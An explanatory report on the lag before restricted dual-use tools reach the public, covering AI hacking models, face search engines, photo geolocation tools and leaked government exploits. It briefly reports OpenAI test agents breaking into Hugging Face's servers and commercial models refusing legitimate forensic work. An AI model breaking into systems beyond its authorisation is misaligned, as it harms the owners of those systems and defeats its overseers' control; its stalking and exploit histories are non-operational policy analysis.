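# How long restricted dual-use AI tools stay out of public hands: past cases and forecasts

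## What "restricted", "public" and "lag" mean

A dual-use tool has both legitimate and harmful uses. The usual example is software that finds security flaws, which can help a company repair its systems or a thief break into them. Developers sometimes give such a tool a restricted release, offering it only to customers or partners they have approved. The public can often get the same ability later from a rival's product, a leak or a free download.

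Claude Mythos Preview took this path in 2026. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced the model, which could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them without human help. According to Just Security, Anthropic had no plan to make it generally available. Instead the company shared it with a consortium of dozens of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the consortium included Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. On 14 August the Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), by the AI writer Nathan Lambert, treats GLM-5.3 as the model that reached Mythos Preview's level. The two announcements are 129 days apart.

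GLM-5.3 came from another company in another country, so it makes more sense to follow the ability than the product. A public copy is any tool of comparable ability that an ordinary person can buy, use or download, whoever made it. The lag is the time from the first restricted use or announcement of an ability to the first public copy. People can use a closed AI model only through its developer's service, whereas anyone can download the parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model and run it. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given date.

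### Four choices behind every figure

The 129 days rest on four choices, and a careful person could have made each of them differently.

The starting date is often hard to establish, because a tool usually works inside the company for some time before the company announces it or admits a first customer, and outsiders rarely learn how long. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's investigation in August traced the intrusion mainly to IM1, a research model that existed only inside the company. Without the break-in, the public might never have had any date for IM1.

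The lag can end on the day a paid product appears, a free one appears, or somebody publishes the model's weights. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, customers could use it at once through Moonshot's service, and the weights followed eleven days later. For OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, Commey counts 264 days from announcement to the release of the largest version's weights. Some users may be unable to run a model even after its weights are published. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which puts it out of reach of a small hospital. Commey therefore wants release records to include four dates for every model: announcement, access through a service, publication of the weights, and actual use by each kind of user.

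Then there is the parity test, the stated measure by which a public copy counts as equal to the restricted original. Commey asks whether a substitute is adequate for a specified job, and notes that a model may replace another for finding flaws without replacing it for carrying out a whole intrusion. Results can move a long way with the test:

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it four months behind on short tasks and seven behind on long simulated attacks.
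- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is early 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. On this test the opening example has not ended in August at all.
- The policy organisation Aspen Digital describes work by Niels Provos, who reproduced some of Mythos's findings with Anthropic models already on sale, by wrapping them in software that lets a model run code and remember earlier steps. On this test the public had the ability from the start, although reproducing a known finding may well be easier than making it.

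The remaining choice is whether a public tool must lack safeguards to count as a copy of a restricted one. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban users, but permanently loses these options once the weights are public, as AISI points out. Safeguards also limit honest users. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial models to reconstruct the July break-in, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A public product that refuses such work is only a partial copy of a restricted tool that does it.

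A hypothetical tool called Gimlet, which finds security flaws, shows how much these choices matter. Its developer has it working internally in January 2024, then announces it and admits the first vetted customers in July. In October, a rival starts selling an equally good service to anyone with a credit card, but the service refuses suspicious requests. In March 2025, a third company publishes the weights of an equally good model with no safeguards.

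| The clock starts | Ends with the paid service (October 2024) | Ends with the open weights (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Gimlet works internally (January 2024) | 9 months | 14 months |
| Announcement and first customers (July 2024) | 3 months | 8 months |

Under the plain definition, the lag is three months. A security agency worried about unmonitored use would say eight months, and a historian who counts from the laboratory stage would say fourteen. If Gimlet also writes working attacks and neither of the later tools does, then no public tool has that ability yet, and none of the four figures applies to it. Two cases can be compared only if all four choices are the same for both.

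### Looking back and looking forward

For AI models, researchers often measure the whole field instead of following a single tool. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best closed models were as capable as the best open-weight model is today. The forward-looking gap is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. The two are easy to confuse because they are equal if the gap stays constant.

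C(t) is the score of the best closed model at time t, and O(t) is the score of the best open-weight model. The backward-looking gap b is how long ago the best closed model had the score that the best open-weight model has now, so C(t − b) = O(t). The forward-looking gap f is how long open-weight models will take to match the best closed model's current score, so O(t + f) = C(t). Anyone with good test results can calculate b today because it depends only on past and present scores, but f depends on a model that nobody has released yet, so it remains a forecast until open-weight models catch up.

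Today's backward-looking gap, b, is the forward-looking gap, f, of b months ago. If b is six months, for example, open-weight models took six months to match the closed frontier of six months ago. Defenders care about today's f, which may be much longer than b if closed models have jumped ahead since then, or shorter if the makers of open-weight models have found a shortcut. AISI cautions that its own measurements, which cover closed models up to February 2026, do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

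Nearly all published gaps are backward-looking, including the four-month average for general ability from Epoch AI, a research group, and the range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Using them to predict how long the newest closed model will stay ahead assumes that the next catch-up will take as long as the last one.

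### Cases that have not ended

Some restricted abilities have no public copy yet. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the final lag is unknown and only a minimum can be recorded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a recent example. Two OpenAI models broke through the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The publicly deployed models run with safeguards on. If a safeguarded product counts as a public copy, this ability may already be public. Otherwise the lag is still running, and is a few days so far if counted from AISI's report.

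Leaving open cases out of a list of lags because they have no number yet makes the average too short. The same problem arises in epidemiology. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) uses records of Covid-19 patients who had all died by 5 April 2020 to study the time from first symptoms to death. A patient whose symptoms began on 20 March appears in those records only if they died in under 16 days, and one whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died in under 5. The average time to death therefore comes out too short, and patients who fell ill later seem to die faster even if the disease has not changed.

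The same happens with tools. Suppose that developers release two restricted tools every January from 2023 to 2026, and that one of each pair reaches the public after 6 months and the other after 36. The true average lag is 21 months. An observer in December 2026 finds five finished cases, with lags of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 36 months, and an average of 12. If the observer looks only at tools from 2024 onward, every finished lag is 6 months, so diffusion seems to have sped up sharply even though it hasn't changed. Both calculations leave out the three tools that are still restricted after 35, 23 and 11 months.

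The distortion grows when cases are multiplying, because a larger share of them is then recent, as *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains for the early phase of an outbreak. The same applies to restricted AI models that write software attacks, with several new ones in 2026 alone. Seaman and colleagues add a limit that no method removes. If the longest follow-up is shorter than the longest real delay, the data cannot show what share of cases have delays longer than the follow-up, and a curve that fits the finished cases perfectly may still be wrong about the rest. The entry for an open case should therefore be a minimum, such as "more than 35 months". Survival statistics, which deals with patients who are still alive when a study ends, can use such an entry alongside the finished ones.

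### Why the length of the lag matters

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities "become available without the same safeguards". By this definition, the lag ends when a version without safeguards appears, even if a paid, monitored service matched the restricted tool months earlier.

Policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) bases a broader strategy on the same interval. It responds to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. The disagreement is over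 whether anyone can keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals indefinitely.

Toner argues that training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous clusters, but to deny everyone a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more machines as the cost falls, and its controls become more invasive and less effective. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land is under suspicion.

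The alternative is to treat the gap as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner's examples of preparation include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. The buffer can be longer than the lag because it starts when people can clearly forecast an ability, which may be before any restricted release. Toner favours lengthening it at both ends, by forecasting earlier and by modestly delaying wide release. An earlier version of this idea appears in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), where Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues urged work on reducing the harm an ability causes at a given level of diffusion, because limiting diffusion gets harder as the number of developers grows.

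Toner does not promise this will work. Progress may be so fast that several threats arrive together, or a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. The argument also does not cover the risk that AI systems escape human control.

A harder objection, made in *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), is that restricted access provides time but includes no plan for using it well. The paper compares this to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. During that time China's vaccines stayed weaker than Western ones and many elderly people went unvaccinated, and the policy ended in a wave of deaths. Restriction also holds back useful products, makes developers' claims hard to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

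Early figures from Mythos Preview support the worry. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source software about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design repairs fast enough. Six weeks is a short time to judge by, and Anthropic did not release the underlying data. Still, the figures suggest that during the lag, flaws were being found faster than maintainers were repairing them.

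Commey puts the objection into a formula. Suppose defenders put protection in place at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries obtain a substitute for the restricted tool at an average rate of λ per year, and public release comes after τ years. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the chance that a given defender is protected before either event is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

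If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4), a one-year window gives the defender an 11 percent chance, and a window that never closed would give about the same chance (one in nine). These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The formula shows why knowing the length of a lag is of little use without also knowing how fast each side moves. Well-equipped adversaries may not wait for a public copy. They may steal the weights or use distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's outputs. Their lag is never longer than the public's and may be much shorter.

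People also disagree about how much harm follows when a buffer runs out. Lambert wrote in autumn 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, that little seemed to have changed and that an open Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. By 30 October, after a run of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it".

The lag defenders need depends on how long their defences take to build. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think a few weeks' lead may have been enough for the defenders of important software, because companies such as Mozilla could use the private model to find and patch holes in their own code. The defences against an AI model that helped people make biological weapons would be vaccines, stockpiles and systems for spotting new pathogens, which take far longer to build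 than a software patch.

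## Face search engines and photo location tools

A face search engine uses a photo of a person to find others of them online, often on pages that give their name. Police use these engines to identify suspects and victims, and a stalker can use one to identify a stranger photographed on a train. Photo location tools use the buildings, plants and road signs in a photo to estimate where it was taken. In both fields, the public had working tools about as early as the police did, and two companies withdrew their public tools and sold them to government agencies instead.

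### How face search works

Face search engines use a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to turn each face into a list of numbers. Its makers train it on many photos of the same people until photos of one person give similar lists and photos of different people give different ones. They then collect photos from the web, run every face through the network, and store each list with the address of the page it came from. When a user submits a photo, the engine runs it through the same network and returns the stored faces with the closest lists. The Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* describes PimEyes, one of the best-known engines, in much the same way.

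The makers have to decide how close two lists must be to count as a match. If photos of two strangers passed as a match once in a million comparisons, a search of 3 billion photos would return about 3,000 wrong ones. With a stricter rule, under which strangers pass once in a billion comparisons, it would return about three, but it would also miss more genuine photos of the person, such as old or blurred ones. A search can only find people who have a photo in the index, so a larger index can find more people, but it needs a better network to keep the wrong matches down.

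### Google's unreleased system and FindFace

Google had such a system long before the public did. On 31 May 2011 its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference that the company had built face recognition technology and "withheld it", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*. He gave privacy as the reason and said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. Earlier that month he had also worried that popularising face recognition might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences, according to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011). The Star Tribune later reported that Schmidt had told a university audience in Minnesota that the system took pictures of a room and identified the people in it.

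The first well-known public face search tool was FindFace, a Russian app. It used an algorithm from the company NTechLab and reached Google's and Apple's app stores in February 2016, according to Help Net Security's *FindFace app heralds the end of public anonymity and privacy?* A user photographed someone, and the app looked for that person's profile on VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Splinter's *The Russian face recognition company that could end public anonymity* describes a man who used it to track down two strangers from a photo he had taken years before, and harassers who used it to expose the real names of amateur porn performers.

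The lag between Schmidt's announcement and FindFace was about four years and eight months, but FindFace could find only people with a VK profile. If the public equivalent has to search the wider web, the lag ends with PimEyes, at about six years or a little more. Other programmers built both products independently, without a leak or an imitation of Google's system, and Google's restraint did not stop them.

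FindFace's public website closed in September 2018 so that its maker, NTechLab, could offer products to governments and businesses, according to Bellingcat's *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019). NTechLab was already talking to police departments and city governments in 2016, and PYMNTS's *NTechLab's FindFace Facial Recognition Technology Has Applications In Retail, Public Safety* describes the company approaching businesses with proposals because few came to it. By January 2020 its software was monitoring feeds from tens of thousands of cameras in Moscow, according to Forbes' *Remember FindFace?* (2020).

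The usual order was therefore reversed. The public tool came nearly four years before the Moscow system, so the lag is negative if that system is treated as the restricted tool. Closing FindFace also did little to stop the Russian public from searching for people by face. By 19 February 2019, about five months after it closed, Bellingcat was writing about a new public site that did the same thing. A site of this kind was still running in January 2020, and Bellingcat called it one of the most "horrifyingly powerful" tools it had used online.

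### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Clearview AI is the best-known restricted tool of this type. In November 2019, New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill received a tip that the company had scraped billions of images from the internet and was offering face search to police departments across the United States, according to WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy*. The newspaper published her investigation on 18 January 2020. The photos came from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other sites, and Clearview had also licensed the app to a handful of companies for security purposes, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Use of Clearview AI's facial recognition app by law enforcement* (2020).

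Clearview claimed to sell only to law enforcement, but a data breach in early 2020 revealed many commercial organisations on its customer list, according to Wikipedia's *Clearview AI*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued that year under an Illinois law that protects biometric data. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals nationwide access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to any customer in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

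By then the public had long had access to PimEyes. Two programmers in Poland founded it in 2017, according to Michigan Public (2023), which described it as a reverse image search "on steroids" that anyone could use. ABC17 News' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool* reported that it showed limited results for free and charged from $29.99 a month for fuller ones. PimEyes may have been founded before its public launch, so the exact lag is uncertain. But FindFace had already launched and closed before Hill got the tip about Clearview, and its Russian successor was running when the story came out, so Clearview's lag was zero or negative for the basic ability to identify a stranger by face.

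The public tools were not its equals, though.

| Tool | Who could use it | What it searched | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system (disclosed 2011) | Nobody outside Google | Photos on the internet | 50% chance of identifying someone from a front-on shot, given at least 13 photos online (Star Tribune) |
| FindFace (2016 to 2018) | Anyone | VK profiles (Splinter) | 73.3% (PYMNTS) |
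| PimEyes (founded 2017) | Anyone | The open web | Some results show the wrong person (Michigan Public) |
| Clearview AI (with police by 2019) | Police, and some companies | More than 3 billion images in 2020 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) | 99%, by the company's own claim (WHYY) |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so readers cannot use them to rank the tools. A score of 73 percent in a search of a million faces may be more impressive than 99 percent in a search of a thousand. Clearview's figure also doesn't show how accuracy differs between groups. Hill reported that the app tended to produce false matches for people of colour.

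Index size is a better guide. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that its index had reached 30 billion images, while the owner of PimEyes told the New York Times that it held nearly 3 billion faces. The gap is roughly tenfold, though images and faces are different units. PimEyes also says it leaves out social media, where many private people have most of their photos. Either tool may easily find someone who appears on a company website or in news photos, but Clearview is more likely to find someone who appears only in friends' Facebook albums.

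The smaller index is still enough for serious uses. In September 2025 US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) wrote to PimEyes's owner about activists who had used the site to identify at least 20 immigration officers. Police departments had been buying the same kind of search. The activist leading the project said the site could identify officers who covered their faces as long as 35 percent of the face was visible.

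Clearview's lag therefore depends on the test. If the test is whether an ordinary person can identify a stranger from a photo, the public had that ability first. If the test is an index as large as Clearview's that includes social media, no public copy is known, so the lag is at least about seven years, counted from November 2019, with no known end. The face recognition network is no longer hard to build. The photos are harder to collect, because websites forbid scraping and courts can punish it. The ACLU settlement kept Clearview's very large photo index away from private buyers, but PimEyes was not a party to the case and kept operating.

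### Face recognition in glasses

A face search engine still requires somebody to take a photo and upload it. In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a way to remove that step. They connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes, so that looking at a stranger could produce a name and other personal details. They released a video but not the software, though both main parts were already on sale to the public.

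On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported that the companion app for Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses, installed on more than 50 million phones, contained code for a face recognition feature called NameTag. The feature was not switched on, but Meta had added core parts of it as early as January, according to Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. Meta called the feature "purely exploratory" and removed the code on 5 June, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). In August, Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, reported on a newly published Meta patent for a system that would recognise people at an event and edit clips of them into a highlight reel.

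NameTag would have been more limited than Clearview. SmarterArticles describes it as comparing faces with profiles stored on the user's own phone, which suggests that it would recognise people already stored there, whereas Clearview and PimEyes search billions of photos of strangers. Meta's decision resembles Google's in 2011, when Google also built face recognition and then held it back. Nothing similar was available to the public then, but by the time Meta withheld NameTag, people had been able to buy less convenient face recognition tools for years. The added convenience still matters, because a feature on millions of pairs of glasses would reach people who would never pay for a search engine or write software to connect it to a camera.

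### Photo location before the chatbots

Locating a photo doesn't require an index of people, and much of the knowledge it uses is ordinary geography. Many players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of a Google Street View scene, have become very good at it. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the game's world champion, places a road in Galicia. Eucalyptus trees suggest northern Portugal or north-west Spain, and flat, wide signposts rule out Portugal.

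In *PIGEON* (2023), Haas, Skreta and colleagues trained a model at Stanford University to play the same game. They started from an OpenAI network that had learned from 400 million captioned images. They divided the world into cells that mostly follow administrative borders, since road signs and markings often change at those borders. The model picks the most likely cells for a photo, then compares the photo with known pictures inside those cells to choose a point. Near misses earned partial credit during training, so the model learned which cells were neighbours. A cell whose centre was 75 km farther from the true location than the correct cell's centre earned about 37 percent of full credit.

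PIGEON named the right country for 92.0 percent of 5,000 Street View locations it had not seen before. Half of its guesses were within about 44 km of the right spot, 40.4 percent were within 25 km, and only 5.4 percent were within a kilometre, which is roughly the right street or neighbourhood. Most photos would give it less information, because in this test it saw four views covering every direction from each location. PIGEON also played 458 GeoGuessr matches against people, beating players in the top 0.01 percent, and won all six games against a leading professional.

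A related model, PIGEOTTO, worked on single ordinary photos. Haas and colleagues published their code but withheld the trained weights of both models because they could be misused.

In about August 2023, a few weeks after the Stanford paper appeared, an engineer named Dan Heinen posted a link on Reddit to GeoSpy, a free tool that estimated a photo's location from its contents. According to Silverman (2025), *AI-enabled geolocation*, Heinen worked for a defence company at the time and had built GeoSpy with his twin brothers as a side project. No common test shows whether it matched PIGEON. heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* reports that the public version could find the right city or area but not the street, which is at least the same general level. By that loose standard, a comparable tool reached the public within weeks.

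Heinen's company, Graylark Technologies, then began marketing GeoSpy to police and government agencies. In October 2024 an officer in the Los Angeles police's robbery and homicide division asked for a single licence, according to emails in 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds*. Meanwhile, some members of the public were asking for help stalking particular women. Heinen pushed back against those requests, and closed public access after a journalist asked about the tool, as 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reports. The tool was restricted by 24 January 2025, when PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* appeared. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* later confirmed purchases by the police in Los Angeles and the sheriff's office in Miami-Dade County,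 Florida.

The closure delayed public access by less than three months. OpenAI released its o3 model in ChatGPT on 16 April 2025, and two days later PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reported that users had found it could work out where their photos were taken. In one example, it correctly identified a library in Australia. This time the substitute was a general chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already used.

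Some researchers would date the public ability earlier. Alan Ritter, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, says that when OpenAI added image input to GPT-4 in 2023, it played down privacy worries by claiming that the model could recognise little beyond cities and famous monuments. His team found that it could recognise more. Ritter's colleague James Hays, who in 2008 was the first to apply machine learning to locating photos, told Georgia Tech that these models are good at the task "even when they're not trained to be good at it". If they are right, a general model gave the public a fair substitute for PIGEON within months, and a developer that withholds a specialised tool cannot count on others to withhold the ability, because they may produce it by accident.

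### How well general models locate photos

The first careful tests after o3's release found only modest gains. In June 2025 Bellingcat gave 25 travel photos to 20 language models and compared their answers with results from Google Lens, Google's free tool for finding similar images. Only a few ChatGPT models beat Lens, and not by much, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* lists them as o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. With 25 photos, one or two lucky guesses can change the ranking, so the test is weak evidence of small differences. It does show that an older public tool was already useful for pictures of well-known places. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), thought the models had "improved dramatically" since the group's 2023 test, but compared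 the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one.

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with three experts, including Casapu, on 500 GeoGuessr scenes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91.2 percent of the scenes and GPT-5 for 88.4 percent. The experts scored between 90.0 and 97.3 percent, and small open-weight models scored 58 to 69 percent. Casapu told Georgia Tech that perhaps only a handful of players could still beat the best models.

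The models were much worse at explaining their answers. The experts wrote down the clues they had used, and the team scored how well each model's list of clues matched theirs. Experts agreed with one another at about 57 out of 100, the best model scored about 44, and a program given the location but not the picture scored 18. Hays suspects that the models identify a place first and then produce evidence for it, some of it made up. Poor explanations matter more to a journalist or a detective, who has to check the answer, than to a stalker, who can go to the place and look.

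The newest test is also the most informative. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested general models on YFCC4k, a set of 4,536 Flickr photos. The Stanford team had tested PIGEOTTO, the withheld model, on the same set in 2023, so the results can be compared. The table gives the percentage of photos that each model placed within a given distance of where they were taken.

| Model | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
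|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGEOTTO (2023, weights withheld) | 10 | 24 | 41 | 62 |
| G3 (2024, specialised, public weights) | 24 | 34 | 44 | 61 |
| G3 without the test photographers' other photos | 9 | 19 | 31 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026, general, closed) | 24 | 41 | 55 | 70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026, general, closed) | 17 | 29 | 40 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025, general, open-weight) | 3 | 13 | 24 | 43 |

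Gemini beats PIGEOTTO at every distance. GPT-6.1 Sol is better than PIGEOTTO at finding the neighbourhood or city, no better at finding the region, and worse at finding the country. Whether GPT-6.1 Sol counts as a public equivalent of PIGEOTTO therefore depends on which distance the parity test uses.

The two G3 rows show a flaw in many such comparisons. About three-quarters of the photos in YFCC4k come from people whose other pictures are in the collection that specialised tools usually learn from or search. A tool can then find the right place by recognising a photographer's camera and habits, which doesn't work for photos by people outside the collection. When Jiang and colleagues removed those photographers from the database that G3 searches, its score within 1 km fell from 24 to 9 percent. Part of that fall occurred because the original database also contained some of the test photos.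 With a control database that left out those photos and was cut at random to the same size, G3 scored 18 percent, so the photographers account for about 60 percent of the drop.

PIGEOTTO was trained on the same Flickr collection, so its 2023 scores are probably too high as well, and the general models probably lead it by more than the table shows. The general models might also have memorised Flickr photos during training. Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. Only about one guess in 180 from either closed model fell within 10 metres of the true location, compared with one in seven for G3 with its original database.

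Gemini's safeguards let it answer at least 82 percent of direct requests for coordinates in these tests, since a refusal counted as a miss and it placed 82 percent of the photos within 2,500 km. The companies can still watch for suspicious users. Among the models that people can run on their own computers, G3 outscored PIGEOTTO within 25 km on the usual version of the test, while the open-weight general models were well behind. A user who wanted to avoid monitoring therefore had a specialised substitute for the Stanford model by 2024 or soon after, but needed some technical skill to run it.

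The ability to find an exact address from a photo may still be restricted. According to 404 Media, the police version of GeoSpy can identify the specific building, in some cases from a photo taken indoors with no view of the street. Gemini placed about one Flickr photo in 13 within 100 metres, and far fewer closely enough to pick out a house. These results are hard to compare, because the evidence for GeoSpy's accuracy is reports of particular successes, and the Flickr test includes many photos that no tool could place exactly. But if parity means finding an address, general models have not reached it on this evidence, and the lag that began when Graylark first offered the ability to police continues.

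## Phone spyware and leaked hacking tools

Most of the tools in this section contain no AI, but they provide the longest record of restricted capabilities leaking. Governments have bought and stockpiled hacking tools for decades, and outsiders have repeatedly stolen, copied or resold them.

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to break in. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Once the maker finds out, it can issue a patch, which protects everyone who installs it. Modern phones have several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits, one for each layer.

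Along with an exploit chain, spyware companies sell governments the program that reads messages and switches on the microphone, the servers that collect the results, and new exploits whenever a patch stops the old ones from working. An exploit loses most of its value when the software maker patches the flaw, but the service can continue for as long as the company keeps finding or buying new flaws. The exploit and the service can take very different amounts of time to reach the public.

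### Cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator imitates a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it. Police use it to locate a suspect's phone or list the phones in an area, and some versions can intercept calls. Americans often call it a StingRay, after a model that the Harris Corporation sold to government agencies. It works because older networks did not require a mast to prove its identity to the phone.

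The problem had a precedent in the early 1990s, when anyone could buy a radio scanner and listen to nearby mobile calls because the analogue networks did not encrypt them. Congress outlawed the sale of new scanners that could pick up the calls instead of looking for ways to make the networks safer, as Pell and Soghoian explain in an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Government Policy on Cell Phone Interception Technology*.

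American investigators had cell-site simulators by 1995, when federal prosecutors in California asked a court to approve the use of one. At the Def Con hacker conference in 2010, a researcher demonstrated a home-made version that cost $1,500, according to *The Further Democratization of Stingray*. The lag was about 15 years, if parity means that an amateur can capture calls from nearby phones. The home-made device worked on second-generation networks and was much worse than police equipment at locating a particular phone. Within a few years, a laptop and a hobbyist's radio card were enough for a basic version.

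In *Your Secret Stingray's No Secret Anymore* (2014), Pell and Soghoian mainly criticize the FBI for continuing to treat phone surveillance equipment as secret after amateurs could build it. They argued that as the technology became cheaper and more widely available, Congress and regulators should address the weaknesses in the networks directly. A government that wants to keep using a flaw has a reason to leave it open, and by 2010 anyone with $1,500 could use the same flaw against the public.

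### Hacking Team and EternalBlue

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its internal files, including the spyware's source code and working exploits for Adobe Flash, a browser add-on that most computers then had. Within about two days criminals had added one of the Flash exploits to exploit kits, ready-made packages that infect the computers of people who visit a malicious web page. Adobe issued a patch on 8 July.

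The exploit became public before a patch existed, which is the worst order for defenders. The length of the lag is unknown because it is unclear when Hacking Team first supplied the exploit to a customer. The company kept selling spyware to governments, and from 2019 it did so under new owners as Memento Labs. Criminals had a copy of its tools as they stood in July 2015 but no supply of new exploits.

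The timeline is better documented for EternalBlue, an exploit the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, after the NSA warned it about the flaw. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Four weeks later, on 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. NotPetya, which used the same exploit, followed on 27 June and caused damage that the White House later put at about $10 billion.

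EternalBlue thus stayed out of public hands for at least five years, and WannaCry used it to cause worldwide harm 28 days after it became public. Microsoft had written a patch for every computer that WannaCry infected through the flaw, but none of them had it installed. For some old versions of Windows, Microsoft gave the patch only to paying customers until after the attack.

At least one capable foreign adversary had NSA hacking tools before they leaked to the public. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group, which it called Buckeye, had been using a version of related NSA tools since March 2016, about 13 months before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought Buckeye had probably reconstructed the tools from traces of an NSA attack, such as recorded network traffic.

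### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

If the NSA had reported the Windows flaw years earlier, the leaked exploit would have been much less useful. Whether an agency should report a flaw depends partly on how likely someone else is to find it independently. Two 2017 studies tried to measure that likelihood, and their estimates differ by a factor of about three.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* in March of that year. It used data on about 200 zero-days from a company that sold exploits to governments and other customers, according to Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before someone reported the flaw to the software's maker or the maker accidentally removed it in an upgrade. A quarter lasted less than 1.51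 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5, as SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports. An exploit typically took 22 days to build.

RAND also estimated that outsiders would find and disclose less than 1 percent of the flaws in a stockpile after ninety days, and about 5.7 percent after one year.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 serious flaws reported in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android operating system. Of these, 15 to 20 percent were reported independently by two or more people within a year. For Android alone, the share was 13.9 percent within 60 days and 20 percent within 90.

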